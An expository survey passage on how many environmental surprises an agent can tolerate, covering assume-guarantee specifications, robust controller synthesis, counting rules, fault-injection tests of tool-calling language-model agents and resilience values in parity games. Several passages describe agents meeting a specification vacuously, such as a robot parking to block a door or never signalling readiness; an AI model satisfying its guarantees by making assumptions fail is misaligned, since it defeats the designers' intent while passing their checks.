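# How many environmental surprises an agent can tolerate before its guarantees fail

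## Guarantees, assumptions and surprises

An agent's tolerance is how much unexpected behaviour in its environment it can absorb while still meeting a guarantee its designers made about it. An agent is any system that chooses actions, such as a warehouse robot, a circuit that shares out access to a data bus, or a language model that issues refunds. Control engineers usually call it a controller, and researchers in reinforcement learning (where a system learns by trial and reward) call it a policy. The environment is everything else that affects the outcome, including floors, users, sensors and other machines. A run is the sequence of states that the agent and environment pass through as they act on each other.

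A guarantee is a promise about a system's runs. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) model a run as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. If a run stops, they treat it as repeating its last state forever. A system has a property if every run it can produce is in the set.

A safety property has the form "never": the robot never hits the obstacle. If a run $\sigma$ breaks a safety property $P$, then some finite opening of it, the first $i$ states $\sigma_i$, is already beyond repair, whatever continuation $\beta$ follows:

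$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\ \forall \beta:\ \sigma_i\beta \notin P.$$

A liveness property has the form "eventually": after every call, the robot eventually reaches the loading area. Here no finite opening $\alpha$ is ever beyond repair, because some continuation still brings the good outcome:

$$\forall \alpha\ \exists \beta:\ \alpha\beta \in P.$$

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so safety and liveness together cover any guarantee about individual runs.

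The distinction affects what one can count. An observer can identify the moment of a collision but not the step at which a delivery failed, because a delivery that has not happened yet may still happen. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) points out that the same is true of conditions on the environment, since a promised event that has not occurred may still occur later. A surprise, meaning a single event in which the environment departs from what the designers assumed, is therefore usually a breach of a "never" condition.

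### The usual form of a guarantee

Hardly any useful guarantee holds in every environment. For example, a robot can't reach the loading area if someone disables its wheels. Designers therefore use conditional guarantees of the form $A \rightarrow G$, which means that the guarantee $G$ holds on every run where the assumptions $A$ hold. The agent fails this specification only on a run where $A$ holds and $G$ does not.

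*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) applies this form to language-model agents that act through tool calls. In one example, the assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and the guarantee is that the agent keeps its refunds within the authorised limit. A monitor gives one of three verdicts on the run so far. "Fail" means the agent has permanently violated the guarantee, "idle" means the assumption has permanently failed, and "active" covers everything else. Idle takes precedence over fail, so once the assumption has permanently failed, no refund of any size counts as a violation of that contract.

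*Synthesizing Robust Systems*, by Bloem, Greimel and colleagues, shows how much this leaves open with the example of a server that must accept up to 1,000 requests a second and answer each within 0.1 seconds. If a 1,001st request arrives in the same second, the server could drop it, answer it late or shut down altogether. All three responses satisfy the specification, because an implication with a false premise is true, but the difference would matter a great deal to anyone who depends on the server.

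A human programmer would probably not write the shutdown on purpose, so the gap is more serious in reactive synthesis, where an algorithm builds the controller directly from its specification. Alonzo Church posed the problem in 1957. The usual method treats it as a game between the environment, which picks the inputs, and the system, which picks the outputs. The controller is a strategy for the system that wins against every possible environment. For specifications in linear temporal logic, a notation for "always", "next" and "eventually", Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed in 1989 that the worst-case running time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the specification. Many tools therefore accept only a fragment called GR(1), which needs less computation and limits assumptions and guarantees to a few simple forms. Language models have recently overtaken the dedicated tools. *Natural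 Synthesis* (2026) paired GPT-5.5 with a model checker, a program that either proves a design correct or returns a counterexample, and solved 1,467 of 1,586 competition problems. The competition's 2025 winner solved 1,297. Whichever method produces the controller, the final check is still against the written specification, and a controller that shuts down at request 1,001 passes it.

### Four goals, of which the usual form meets one

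In their 2014 paper, Bloem and colleagues list four things a designer should want from a system. *Be Correct* is the ordinary requirement $A \rightarrow G$. *Don't be Lazy* means fulfilling the guarantee as well as possible even when an assumption has failed. For example, a flight control system designed for fewer than 100 planes arriving at once could stop serving planes altogether when the 101st appears and still count as correct. *Never Give Up* means trying to succeed even when no strategy can force success against a hostile environment, because the real environment may not be hostile. The planes are unlikely to all signal an emergency at the same time, for instance. *Cooperate* means letting the environment meet the assumptions, and helping if possible. Otherwise an agent could satisfy $A \rightarrow G$ by making an assumption fail, like a coach who promises to win if no player gets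 injured and then injures one.

Standard synthesis meets only *Be Correct*, and the authors found that every alternative they surveyed fell short in at least one respect. GR(1) synthesis is slightly stricter than the plain implication, because the agent may not break a safety guarantee until the environment has broken a safety assumption. That rule doesn't protect "eventually" guarantees, because an agent can withhold a grant forever, and so force the environment to break an assumption, without itself breaking a guarantee at any identifiable moment.

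*Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (Krishna, Mallik and Suman, 2026) describes a vacuum robot that must keep visiting every room provided that every door keeps opening. If one door stays shut, the robot has satisfied its specification and may stop cleaning the rooms it can still reach. It can also satisfy the specification by parking beside a door and blocking it. To prevent this, the researchers compute in advance a strategy for each set of doors that might keep opening, and none of these strategies blocks a door. The robot then watches the doors and shifts towards the strategy that fits. In their benchmarks, its choice settled within a few hundred steps. The proof that it settles assumes that the set of doors that keep opening does not depend on how the robot moves.

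### How many, how large, how fast

Of these goals, *Don't be Lazy* is the most natural to quantify, by measuring how far beyond its assumptions the agent still delivers. For the overloaded server, that could mean the number of overloaded seconds it survives, the largest overload it survives in any one second, or the delay before it again answers within 0.1 seconds. A server can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

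*Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) studies how much disturbance it takes to break a winning strategy. It gives every disturbance the same weight, so the answer is a number of disturbances. With unequal weights, the answer would be a total weight. When only infinitely many disturbances can break the strategy, the paper measures how frequent they must be. A tolerance number is likewise a count. It is the largest number of surprises, under a stated counting rule, after which the guarantee still holds.

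Resilience can also be defined by the size of disturbances instead of their number. *Maximally Resilient Controllers under Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) allows a disturbance at every step of a run but confines each one to a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around zero. The system's resilience from a given starting point is the largest $\varepsilon$ for which every possible disturbed run still meets the specification. Even if this $\varepsilon$ is large, a single disturbance outside the ball may cause the agent to fail.

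If surprises keep arriving, a guarantee also depends on how quickly the agent recovers. *INPROVF* (2025), a paper on repairing robot controllers, mentions earlier controllers that tolerate a fixed number of consecutive violations, provided that violation-free intervals separate the groups. Such a guarantee is of little use unless we know how long those intervals must be. If the agent needs a minute to recover and the next group arrives after ten seconds, the two groups are in effect one larger group.

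### A robot that tolerated too much

In *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis*, Ehlers and Raman (2014) develop automatic checks for specifications, reasoning that synthesis replaces the problem of designing the right system with that of designing the right specification. One check computes how many temporary violations, or "glitches", a controller could tolerate while still meeting the specification. They give a small example in which this count came out wrong.

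Their delivery robot moves on a grid that contains an obstacle and a goal region. At each step the controller reads the robot's position and chooses left, right, up or down. It must never hit the obstacle, and whenever it receives a signal called "moveit" it must eventually visit the goal region. The designers assume that:

1. the robot's x coordinate always changes as the controller requested;
2. its y coordinate always changes as the controller requested;
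3. its position never jumps by more than one cell at a time in either coordinate;
4. "moveit" arrives only if the controller switched on its "ready" signal in the previous round.

The designers expected the robot to survive one violation of assumption 1 or 2, a slipping wheel for instance. The check returned five.

The robot was five times as tough as expected, which Ehlers and Raman correctly took as a hint that the specification contained an error. The specification did not require the robot ever to switch on "ready". A controller could leave the signal off for ever, and assumption 4 would then rule out any "moveit". Without a "moveit", the robot never had to approach the goal region, which lies one cell away from the obstacle. A separate check also showed that some controller could satisfy the specification with "ready" permanently false.

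Distance most plausibly explains why the figure is exactly five. Under Assumption 3, each glitch can move the robot by only one cell, so a robot that waits in a distant part of the grid has several cells to spare. Ehlers and Raman then added the missing guarantee, that the robot must switch on "ready" again and again. With this guarantee, the robot has to accept calls and travel to the goal region, where it has one cell to spare, and the check returned one.

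Both calculations were correct. Five is the correct tolerance for a robot that never has to deliver anything. Weakening a guarantee never lowers the best achievable tolerance and may raise it, so an agent with no duties would have the highest tolerance. A high tolerance reported without its guarantee is therefore not evidence of a good agent.

The number of glitches tolerated also depends on the agent. Five and one are the figures for the best controller each specification permits. A controller that meets the corrected specification but steers the robot right along the edge of the obstacle might fail after a single glitch.

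The number of surprises an agent can tolerate also depends on the model of the environment. In the example, Assumption 3 fixes the size of every glitch. Without it, one slide of several cells could end the run, however many glitches the agent was calculated to tolerate. The wording of an assumption can matter even more. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, discuss an arbiter, a circuit that shares a bus between two devices. It must eventually grant every request, never grant both devices at once, and grant nothing while a third party has locked the bus. A permanent lock would make that impossible, so the specification assumes that nobody ever locks the bus. Under that wording, a single lock is a surprise, and the arbiter no longer has to meet its guarantees afterwards. If the specification instead assumes that the bus becomes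 free again and again, the arbiter can meet all its original guarantees with the same bus and users, despite any number of temporary locks, because those locks no longer count as surprises.

Georgescu and colleagues warn that designers may choose assumptions mainly to make synthesis succeed, with less concern for whether they describe the world. A tolerance number that counts breaches of such assumptions may not describe the world either. The number depends on the agent, the environment model and the guarantee, so changing any of them requires recomputing it.

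### What the number is for

When the guarantee and the environment model are fixed, the number lets a designer choose between agents that are all formally correct. In *Synthesizing Robust Systems*, Bloem and colleagues compare three arbiters that must answer each request at the next step, assuming that the two clients never make requests at the same time. All three satisfy the specification, so a plain check of $A \rightarrow G$ cannot distinguish them. After one simultaneous request, however, the first can keep failing forever. In the long run, the second fails at most twice per environment error, and the third at most once. If both clients make requests at every step, the second arbiter eventually grants neither, while the third keeps granting one.

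An operator can also use the number of surprises an agent can tolerate to decide where and how it should work. If the delivery robot can tolerate one glitch at a time, it should work on a floor where its wheels slip rarely enough for it to regain its distance from the obstacle between slips. On a more slippery floor, the operator could move the goal region further from the obstacle, which changes the environment model and should let the robot tolerate more glitches.

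Finally, an agent can use the limit to decide when to stop. Once it has absorbed as many surprises as it can tolerate, the next one may break its guarantee, so it should halt or call for help before then. Bloem and colleagues describe a controller by Li and colleagues that works on a related principle. It tracks whether the environment is following a course that could force a failure, and if so, it alerts a human operator while a minimum number of steps still remains. It must not raise an alert when no intervention is necessary. Counting surprises also requires detecting each one as it happens and distinguishing it from the agent's own mistakes. The monitor that Xiao and colleagues built for tool-using language models makes this distinction, but only for assumptions that its designers have written down in terms of events it can observe.

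## Deciding what one surprise is and how to add surprises up

The bus arbiter's designers assumed that nobody ever locks the bus. If someone locks it for ten steps, that could count as one surprise, because there was one lock, or as ten, because the assumption was false at ten steps. An arbiter with a tolerance number of three survives if we count locks, but may fail if we count steps. The number means little without a definition of what counts as a surprise, how surprises are added up and what counts as a failure.

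### What to count

Researchers who work from written specifications usually count steps. In *Specification and Reactive Synthesis of Robust Controllers*, Pandya and Wakankar (2019) check the assumption at every time step and add one to the count whenever it is false. This unit is easy to log, but it counts one long event as many surprises, as with the ten-step lock.

Another unit is the overridden action. In *Optimally Resilient Strategies in Pushdown Safety Games*, Neider, Totzke and Zimmermann count events in which the system does something other than what its controller prescribed. For example, the delivery robot's controller requests "left", but a wheel slips and the robot stays where it is. Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann (2017) look for the strategies that survive as many of these disturbances as possible. Counting overridden actions doesn't require a list of assumptions, but it misses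 some surprises. If a faulty sensor leads the controller to request the wrong move and the robot carries it out, the fault isn't counted because the robot did what its controller prescribed.

Huang, Schewe and colleagues (2012), in *Rapid Recovery for Systems with Scarce Faults*, count failed components. Their running example is a flight computer with several processors and several copies of its memory. When a memory copy fails, the controller can assign a free processor to restore it, and that processor can't do other work until it finishes. One surprise can therefore last for many steps, and it does harm mainly by tying up spare capacity. If no processor is free for any recovery action, the system fails permanently.

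For a language-model agent, the obvious unit of surprise is the failed tool call. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) study agents that call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such calls, in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*. A call fails if its result is late, missing, wrong or unusable. The researchers distinguish the failure from the fault that causes it, such as a misconfigured server.

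Even with an agreed unit, someone has to decide how to continue counting after a violation. Bloem and colleagues give an example in which a client requests the bus at two steps in a row and the arbiter never answers. If the counter returns to its starting state after the first missed answer, it loses the second request, which arrived at that same step, and counts one violation. If it keeps that request, it counts two. Their example concerns the arbiter's errors, but counting the environment's errors requires the same decision.

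### One fault, dozens of failed calls

How many failures a fault causes depends mainly on how long it persists. Iannillo and colleagues use three standard categories:

- A permanent fault makes every call fail until someone outside the system corrects it. An expired password is an example.
- A transient fault is short-lived and goes away without intervention, like a dropped connection.
- An intermittent fault comes and goes, with its failures clustered in time, like a server that times out whenever it is busy.

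The researchers tested agents by placing a program that caused faults between each agent and its tools. The program drew a fault at the first tool call of a run, and if the fault was permanent, as most were, every later call failed too. The dose, meaning the number of faults that reached the agent in one run, ranged from zero to several dozen. It was zero if the agent never called a tool or if the program drew an intermittent fault that never occurred.

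The dose also depends on the agent. Agents averaged 7.5 failed calls per run when a permanent fault corrupted the tools' answers without any error message, and 4.2 when the tools returned explicit errors. If one agent gives up after one error and another retries the same broken tool forty times, their doses are one and forty, but it would be misleading to say that the second agent tolerated forty times as much.

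It is better to count permanent faults by cause, so that one broken tool is one surprise. For transient faults, the number of failed calls is a reasonable measure. Measuring an intermittent fault requires both the number of episodes and their length.

Whether a fault persists also determines the right response, since retrying helps with a transient fault and wastes time on a permanent one. The agents in this test generally retried with small changes to the request, as if every fault were transient. One agent reasoned that it might lack permission and could stop, but it kept trying until it ran out of turns.

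### Accidents and opponents

A count of surprises leaves open who or what chooses when each one happens. Iannillo and colleagues inject only everyday production faults and exclude attackers. Huang and colleagues assume a malicious opponent who can cause failures at the worst possible times, but only a limited number in close succession. They considered modeling failures probabilistically instead, but the true probabilities are usually unknown, and finding even a nearly optimal controller for such a model seemed to require too much computation.

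A tolerance number that holds against an opponent also holds against accidents, because the opponent could have chosen any sequence of surprises that chance produces. But a number that holds against accidents may not hold against an opponent. If the delivery robot's wheels slip at random, most slips will probably happen on open floor, and the robot may survive twenty of them. An opponent who can choose when the wheels slip only has to wait until the robot is next to the obstacle. The opponent also has no reason to give the robot time to recover, so a guarantee that depends on gaps between surprises offers little protection against attacks.

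### Reporting a set instead of a number

Some surprises are so different in kind that adding them together tells us little. Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems*, report which surprises an agent tolerates instead of how many. They model the environment as a set of states $Q$ and a set of actions $Act$, with transitions that lead from one state to another by some action. A deviation is a set of extra transitions:

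$$d \subseteq Q \times Act \times Q.$$

The agent tolerates a deviation $d$ if it keeps its safety guarantee when the environment can also make every transition in $d$. The safety envelope is the set of the largest tolerated deviations, except any the designer has ruled out as physically impossible or irrelevant.

One of their case studies is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose design flaw caused fatal overdoses. A nurse is supposed to choose X-ray or electron mode, press Enter, wait for the message "beam ready" and then fire the beam. The guarantee is that a part called the flattener is in place whenever the machine fires an X-ray beam. In the researchers' models, both the Therac-25 and the Therac-20 keep this guarantee when the nurse follows the procedure, so an ordinary check can't distinguish them.

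The Therac-25 tolerates some departures from the procedure, such as pressing Enter repeatedly after choosing a mode. The Therac-20 tolerates all of these and more. Comparing the two envelopes exposed a critical software bug in the Therac-25, and fixing it in the model made the envelopes equal.

An extra transition remains available throughout the run, so the agent must tolerate it any number of times. An envelope can therefore show that a mistake is harmless however often the nurse makes it, but we need a count to represent a mistake that is harmless twice and fatal the third time.

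Envelopes are also harder to compare and to compute. One agent is at least as robust as a second if every deviation in the second's envelope fits inside one in the first's. If each agent tolerates something that the other doesn't, neither is more robust. The number of possible deviations grows exponentially with the size of the environment. With only five states and four actions, there are $5 \times 4 \times 5 = 100$ possible transitions and therefore $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible deviations. Meira-Góes and colleagues turn the task into a controller synthesis problem to avoid checking each deviation individually.

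### Adding surprises up

Suppose a monitor logs 30 steps of an agent's run, and the assumption fails at steps 2, 3, 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20. Let $v_i = 1$ if step $i$ is a surprise, meaning the assumption fails there, and $v_i = 0$ otherwise. The table applies four counting rules to this log, with $b = 5$. Under each rule, the agent must meet its guarantee at step $t$ as long as the count is at most $k$.

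| Rule | Count at step $t$ | Highest count in this log |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $\sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i$ | 7 |
| Since the last recovery period | $\sum_{i=r}^{t} v_i$, where $r$ is the first step after the latest $b$ clean steps in a row (or step 1 if there were none) | 5 |
| Window | $\sum_{i=t-b+1}^{t} v_i$ | 3 |
| Unbroken run | Number of surprises in a row, ending at step $t$ | 2 |

The total suits a mission with a fixed end and no opportunity for repair. The synthesis tool in *DCSYNTH* (Wakankar, Pandya and Matteplackel, 2017) accepts it as one of its rules. But the total does not account for recovery. Huang and colleagues describe a system with $2k+1$ identical copies that vote on each output. After $k$ copies fail, the majority is still correct and the controller has not had to act. But the failed copies are never repaired, so the next round of faults will break the system. A system that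 repairs its copies between failures is far safer, yet it may have the same worst-case total, since $k+1$ failures at once would break it too.

Limiting the number of consecutive surprises makes sense if the agent needs only one clean step to recover. *Specifiable robustness in reactive synthesis* (2022) gives the example of a system whose inputs may be misread for at most $k$ steps in a row. Under this rule, steps 12 to 20 of the log look harmless because no two surprises there are adjacent. But that stretch would be the most dangerous part of the log for an agent that needs two clean steps to recover.

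A limit of $k$ surprises per window works better when surprises keep coming at a moderate rate. Control engineers use similar limits for missed deadlines. The limit doesn't restrict when surprises occur within the window, so the agent must also cope with all $k$ arriving in succession.

Counting violations since the last recovery period suits an agent that needs an uninterrupted stretch to finish a repair. Researchers call an agent $(k,b)$-resilient if it keeps its guarantee as long as at most $k$ violations occur between one run of $b$ violation-free steps and the next. Georgescu and colleagues note that this definition also assumes a finite number of violations, and they don't use it because they want to allow violations that recur forever.

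For the same $k$ and $b$, the agent must keep its guarantee in more cases under the window rule than under the recovery rule. Suppose $k = 1$, $b = 3$ and a surprise arrives at every third step. Every window of three steps contains exactly one surprise, so under the window rule the agent must keep its guarantee forever. But there are never three steps in a row without a surprise, so under the recovery rule the count reaches two at the second surprise and the agent no longer has to keep its guarantee.

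The gap that separates one burst from the next depends on how long the agent takes to recover. Huang and colleagues place two failures in the same group if the system could not have recovered between them. In the log above, the largest burst contains two surprises for an agent that needs one clean step to recover, and five for an agent that needs five clean steps. An agent that needs ten never recovers between step 2 and step 20, so all seven surprises form a single burst. Measuring the size of a burst therefore requires knowing the agent's recovery time as well as the environment's log. Pandya and Wakankar use "burst error" more narrowly, for an unbroken run.

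### After the limit

A rule also has to specify what the agent must guarantee after the count exceeds $k$. Pandya and Wakankar define two versions of most of their rules. In one, the guarantee lapses permanently the first time the environment exceeds the limit. In the other, the guarantee applies again as soon as the recent past is back within the limit.

They compared the two versions on an arbiter with four clients. The arbiter must answer within three steps any client that keeps requesting, assuming that no more than two clients make requests at once. Random inputs break this assumption at 5 steps in 16. The researchers first built controllers that did only what each rule required, with $k = 1$ and $b = 3$. In the long run, the controllers built for permanent lapse met their guarantees at 0% of steps, because random inputs eventually exceed any such limit. The controllers built for the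 recoverable version met theirs at 54% of steps with the recovery rule and 77% with the window rule.

They then set the synthesis tool to build controllers that met the guarantees as often as possible, even when the rule did not require it. Every controller, whatever its rule, now met them at more than 99% of steps. The counting rule determines what a designer can promise, but an agent may do much better in practice. Two of these controllers that meet the guarantees equally often on average can still differ in which sequences of surprises they are certain to survive.

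### Errors per surprise

The rules so far ask when a guarantee stops holding. If an occasional error is acceptable, it may be more useful to ask how many errors each surprise causes. Bloem and colleagues call a system $k$-robust if there is a constant $d$ such that, at every point of every run,

$$\text{system errors} \le k \cdot \text{environment errors} + d.$$

Here $k$ is a rate of damage, so a smaller $k$ is better. The designer decides how much weight to give each error, and might give more to granting the bus to two clients at once than to a late answer.

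The ratio suits a service that handles many requests, such as the arbiter, but is little use for a robot that must never hit an obstacle. It also describes only the long run. A system that meets its ordinary specification makes no errors if the environment makes none, but after a single surprise it may make as many as $k + d$ errors. Bloem and colleagues show that $d$ need not exceed the number of states in the system multiplied by the largest penalty for one error. This limit is weak for a large system, and they leave minimising $d$ to later work.

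### A 20-hour flight

Huang and colleagues show how much the counting rule can matter with the example of an aircraft that flies for 20 hours. A component fails every 10 hours on average, at random and independently of earlier failures, and each repair takes 36 seconds. The expected number of failures is $20/10 = 2$, and the actual number $N$ follows a Poisson distribution. If the controller's guarantee covers $k$ failures in total, the chance that the flight exceeds this limit is

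$$P(N > k) = 1 - e^{-2}\sum_{i=0}^{k}\frac{2^i}{i!}.$$

For $k = 1$ this is $1 - 3e^{-2}$, or 59.4%. For $k = 2$ it is $1 - 5e^{-2}$, or 32.3%. (The paper prints 33.3%, which is probably a slip, since its other figures agree with the formula.)

Now suppose that the guarantee covers bursts of up to $k$ failures, with any number of bursts. To exceed a burst of one, a second failure must arrive before the first repair is finished. The repair takes 0.01 hours, so the chance of this is $1 - e^{-0.01/10}$, or about 1 in 1,000. Failures come every 10 hours, so a burst of two comes about every 10,000 hours, and the chance of one during the flight is about $20/10{,}000 = 0.2\%$. Each further failure in the burst must also arrive within a repair time, which makes the burst another 1,000 times rarer. With flight time $T$, mean time between failures $M$ and repair time $r$, the chance of exceeding a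 burst of $k$ is approximately

$$\frac{T}{M}\left(\frac{r}{M}\right)^{k} = 2 \times 10^{-3k}.$$

| $k$ | Chance of more than $k$ failures in total | Chance of a burst of more than $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.4% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 32.3% | 0.0002% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 0.0000002% |

Failures are equally frequent in both columns, but a failure in the first hour still counts towards the total 19 hours later, even though the system repaired it within 36 seconds. A guarantee based on the total would have to cover seven failures before the chance of more failures than that fell below 0.2%.

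Both columns can describe the same controller. If it can handle one failure at a time but not two at once, its worst-case total and the largest burst it can survive are both one. The 59.4% is then the chance that the flight goes beyond what the total covers, while 0.2% is a much better estimate of the chance that something goes wrong.

The small figures depend on fast repairs and independent failures. If each repair took an hour, the chance of two failures within one repair time would be about 16%. If one failure in a hundred immediately caused another, for example because two components shared a power supply, the chance of a burst of two would rise from 0.2% to about 2%, however fast the repairs were.

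### What counts as failing

To count how many surprises an agent can tolerate, we also need a yes-or-no test of whether its guarantee still holds. Such a test is easy to define for collisions, but harder when performance declines gradually. The language-model agents that Iannillo and colleagues tested usually finished their tasks despite the faults, but often with much worse answers. The number of faults they tolerate therefore depends on how bad an answer must be to count as a failure.

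A designer can specify which guarantees the agent may drop as more assumptions break, instead of setting a single threshold. Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues illustrate this in *Robustness in the Presence of Liveness* with philosophers at a round table who have one chopstick between each pair of neighbours. A philosopher needs two chopsticks to eat, so neighbours can't eat at the same time. A scheduler decides who eats and must ensure that every hungry philosopher eventually eats, assuming that everyone who is eating eventually becomes full.

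Suppose there are five philosophers and one of them never becomes full. A scheduler that serves one philosopher at a time lets the other four starve. A second scheduler, which serves fixed pairs and waits for both to finish, lets three starve. A third, which serves anyone whose chopsticks are free, lets only the greedy philosopher's two neighbours starve. All three schedulers satisfy the ordinary specification.

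It may take more than one entry in a schedule to tell two agents apart. For example, with seven philosophers, one scheduler might let two eat at a time and another three. If one philosopher never stops eating, two others starve under either scheduler. If two never stop, up to five others starve under the first scheduler and up to four under the second.

The researchers count broken assumptions and lost guarantees, not individual events, because nobody can identify the moment at which an "eventually" condition fails. A philosopher can eat slowly a hundred times without breaking an assumption, and breaks one only by never stopping. Since the scheduler can't tell a long meal from an endless one, it can never treat a long meal as an excuse to break a safety guarantee. Neighbours must never eat at the same time, however many philosophers refuse to stop.

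Counting lost guarantees treats them all as equally important, which is reasonable in the dining philosophers problem but not for most machines. The designer can instead name the guarantees that must survive. *DCSYNTH* lets the designer specify a reduced set of guarantees that the controller must keep whenever a reduced set of assumptions holds.

Georgescu and colleagues use a pump in a coal mine to show why it matters how a guarantee is reduced. The pump must run when the water is high and must be off when there is methane, because running it then could cause an explosion. The designers assume that high water and methane never occur together, but one day they do. If we delete only the false assumption, no controller can meet both guarantees, so one of them must be deleted too. Deleting the methane guarantee produces a controller that always runs the pump, while deleting the water guarantee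 produces one that never runs it. A better solution is to weaken the water guarantee so that the pump must run when the water is high and there is no methane. The pump then behaves as before except when high water and methane occur together.

The researchers built a search that weakens assumptions and guarantees in small steps like this. In all five of their case studies, it found a specification that kept all the original guarantees and that they ranked above those obtained by deletion. A pump can't be on and off at once, so a pump specification that keeps both guarantees must still assume that the controller won't face both dangers together. The search went through more than 4,500 candidate specifications for this small example. The researchers consider it too slow to use while a system is running, so designers would have to anticipate the surprises and prepare the reduced specifications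 in advance.

With a schedule, an agent has a separate tolerance number for each guarantee. Under the weakened water guarantee, the pump stays off when methane is present, however often high water and methane coincide, so the tolerance number for the methane guarantee is unlimited. The tolerance number for the original water guarantee, to pump whenever the water is high, is zero.

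## Computing the exact number from a finite model

If a designer can list every position that an agent and its environment may reach, an algorithm can compute the exact maximum number of surprises that an agent can be designed to tolerate. Dallal, Neider and Tabuada (2016), in *Synthesis of safety controllers robust to unmodeled intermittent disturbances*, solved the problem for safety guarantees. Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann, in *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers*, extended the solution to a much wider class of guarantees, including guarantees that something will eventually happen. Both papers count overridden actions as surprises.

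### A game with disturbances

The model is a game on a finite graph. Each vertex stands for one position of the whole system, and a token marks the current position. The agent moves the token at some vertices, $V_0$, and the environment moves it at the rest, $V_1$. Every vertex has at least one ordinary edge leading out of it, so a run never ends. The designer then adds disturbance edges, which start only at the agent's vertices:

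$$D \subseteq V_0 \times V.$$

Whenever the agent moves, a disturbance may override its choice and send the token along one of these edges. The winning condition is the set of runs that meet the guarantee. It depends only on which vertices the token visits, so a run that breaks the guarantee counts as a loss even if a disturbance caused the violation.

The designer doesn't have to specify how often disturbances occur. If the environment could cause them at will, it could always break the guarantee. A realistic model of their frequency would be hard to build and would make the game much larger. Neider and colleagues therefore treat disturbances as rare events and leave their timing open. An agent has a tolerance number of three only if it wins every run with at most three disturbances, even if an opponent chooses when they occur.

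A robot's wheel may slip and still leave the robot in the cell it was heading for. Neider and colleagues call such a disturbance inconsequential, and the agent can ignore it. A consequential disturbance moves the token to a vertex other than the one the agent chose. The agent can detect this without a special fault sensor by comparing where it meant to go with where it is, which requires it to always know its true position.

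### Writing a guarantee as colours

The standard way to express a guarantee in these games is a parity condition. The designer labels each vertex $v$ with a non-negative integer $\Omega(v)$, called its colour. A run is infinite and there are only finitely many colours, so at least one colour must recur forever. The agent wins if the largest colour that recurs forever is even:

$$\limsup_{i \to \infty} \Omega(v_i) \text{ is even.}$$

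Suppose the delivery robot must visit the goal region again and again. The designer can give the goal region colour 2 and every other position colour 1. If the robot keeps returning, the largest recurring colour is 2 and the robot wins, but if it stops returning, only 1 recurs and it loses.

A collision needs an extra step, because a parity condition depends only on what happens infinitely often. The designer can give the obstacle colour 1 and make its only outgoing edge a loop back to itself, so that a robot that hits it once stays at colour 1 forever. More complicated guarantees may require the graph to record some history, such as whether a call is still waiting for an answer. With enough memory, parity conditions can express every guarantee in linear temporal logic.

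### Finite, ω and ω+1

Neider and colleagues introduce their values with a story. Donald keeps asking his daughter Alice to fetch water in a clay jug. If she goes herself, nothing can go wrong, so she can withstand any number of disturbances. If she sends her brother Bob, Donald may get angry that she didn't go herself. This is acceptable as long as it doesn't happen infinitely often, so she can withstand any finite number of disturbances. If she sends her younger brother Charlie, he may drop the jug and break it, so she can't withstand even one disturbance.

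Each vertex has a resilience value, which is the best that any strategy can do from there. The symbol $\omega$ stands for the first infinite number, and $\omega + 1$ for the next one.

| Resilience value | What the best strategy survives | Tolerance number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It can lose even without a disturbance | None |
| $k$, from 1 upwards | $k-1$ disturbances, but not $k$ | $k-1$ |
| $\omega$ | Any finite number, but not infinitely many | No finite limit |
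| $\omega+1$ | Infinitely many | No limit |

The papers call a strategy "$k$-resilient" if it survives $k-1$ disturbances, so a 1-resilient strategy wins when nothing goes wrong. The value is the smallest number of disturbances that can defeat the best strategy if they come at the right moments. When the value is finite, the tolerance number is one less. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* calls the corresponding number for a given strategy its breaking point.

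The value $\omega$ arises only with "eventually" guarantees. A collision happens at a definite step, and only finitely many disturbances can come before it. A strategy that avoids collisions under every finite number of disturbances therefore avoids them under infinitely many too. A delivery guarantee, by contrast, can have the value $\omega$. The robot then resumes its deliveries once the disturbances stop, however many there were, but it may never deliver again if they go on forever.

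### The two updates

The algorithm first runs an ordinary game solver, which ignores the disturbance edges and finds the vertices from which the environment can win. These vertices get rank 0, and all others start without a rank. The algorithm then alternates between two operations.

The disturbance update looks one disturbance ahead. If a disturbance edge leads from $v$ to a vertex with rank 3, then $v$ can have rank 4 at most. In general,

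$$r'(v) = \min\big(\{r(v)\} \cup \{r(v') + 1 : (v,v') \in D,\ r(v') \text{ is defined}\}\big),$$

where $r(v)$ drops out if $v$ has no rank yet.

The risk update deals with ordinary moves. For each rank $k$ in use, the solver finds the set $A_k$ of vertices from which the environment can force one of two outcomes without any disturbance: either the run breaks the guarantee, or the token reaches a vertex of rank $k$ or lower. Each vertex then gets the smallest $k$ that applies to it:

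$$r'(v) = \min\{k : v \in A_k\}.$$

When neither update changes anything, every vertex with a rank has its final value. The remaining vertices have the value $\omega$ or $\omega+1$.

To separate these two cases, the algorithm builds a new game, called a rigged game. At each of the agent's vertices, the environment first decides whether to use a disturbance edge or let the agent move. The agent wins the rigged game from exactly the vertices where it can survive infinitely many disturbances, so those vertices get $\omega + 1$ and the rest get $\omega$.

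### A game with ten vertices

Neider and colleagues demonstrate the method on a parity game with ten vertices. The agent moves at $v_2$, $v_4$, $v_5$, $v_7$ and $v_9$, and the environment moves at the other five.

Only $v_1$ is lost from the start. It has colour 1, and the only possible run from it breaks the guarantee, so it gets rank 0.

The agent can win from $v_2$, which has colour 2, by staying there forever. But a disturbance edge leads from $v_2$ to $v_1$, so the first disturbance update gives $v_2$ rank 1.

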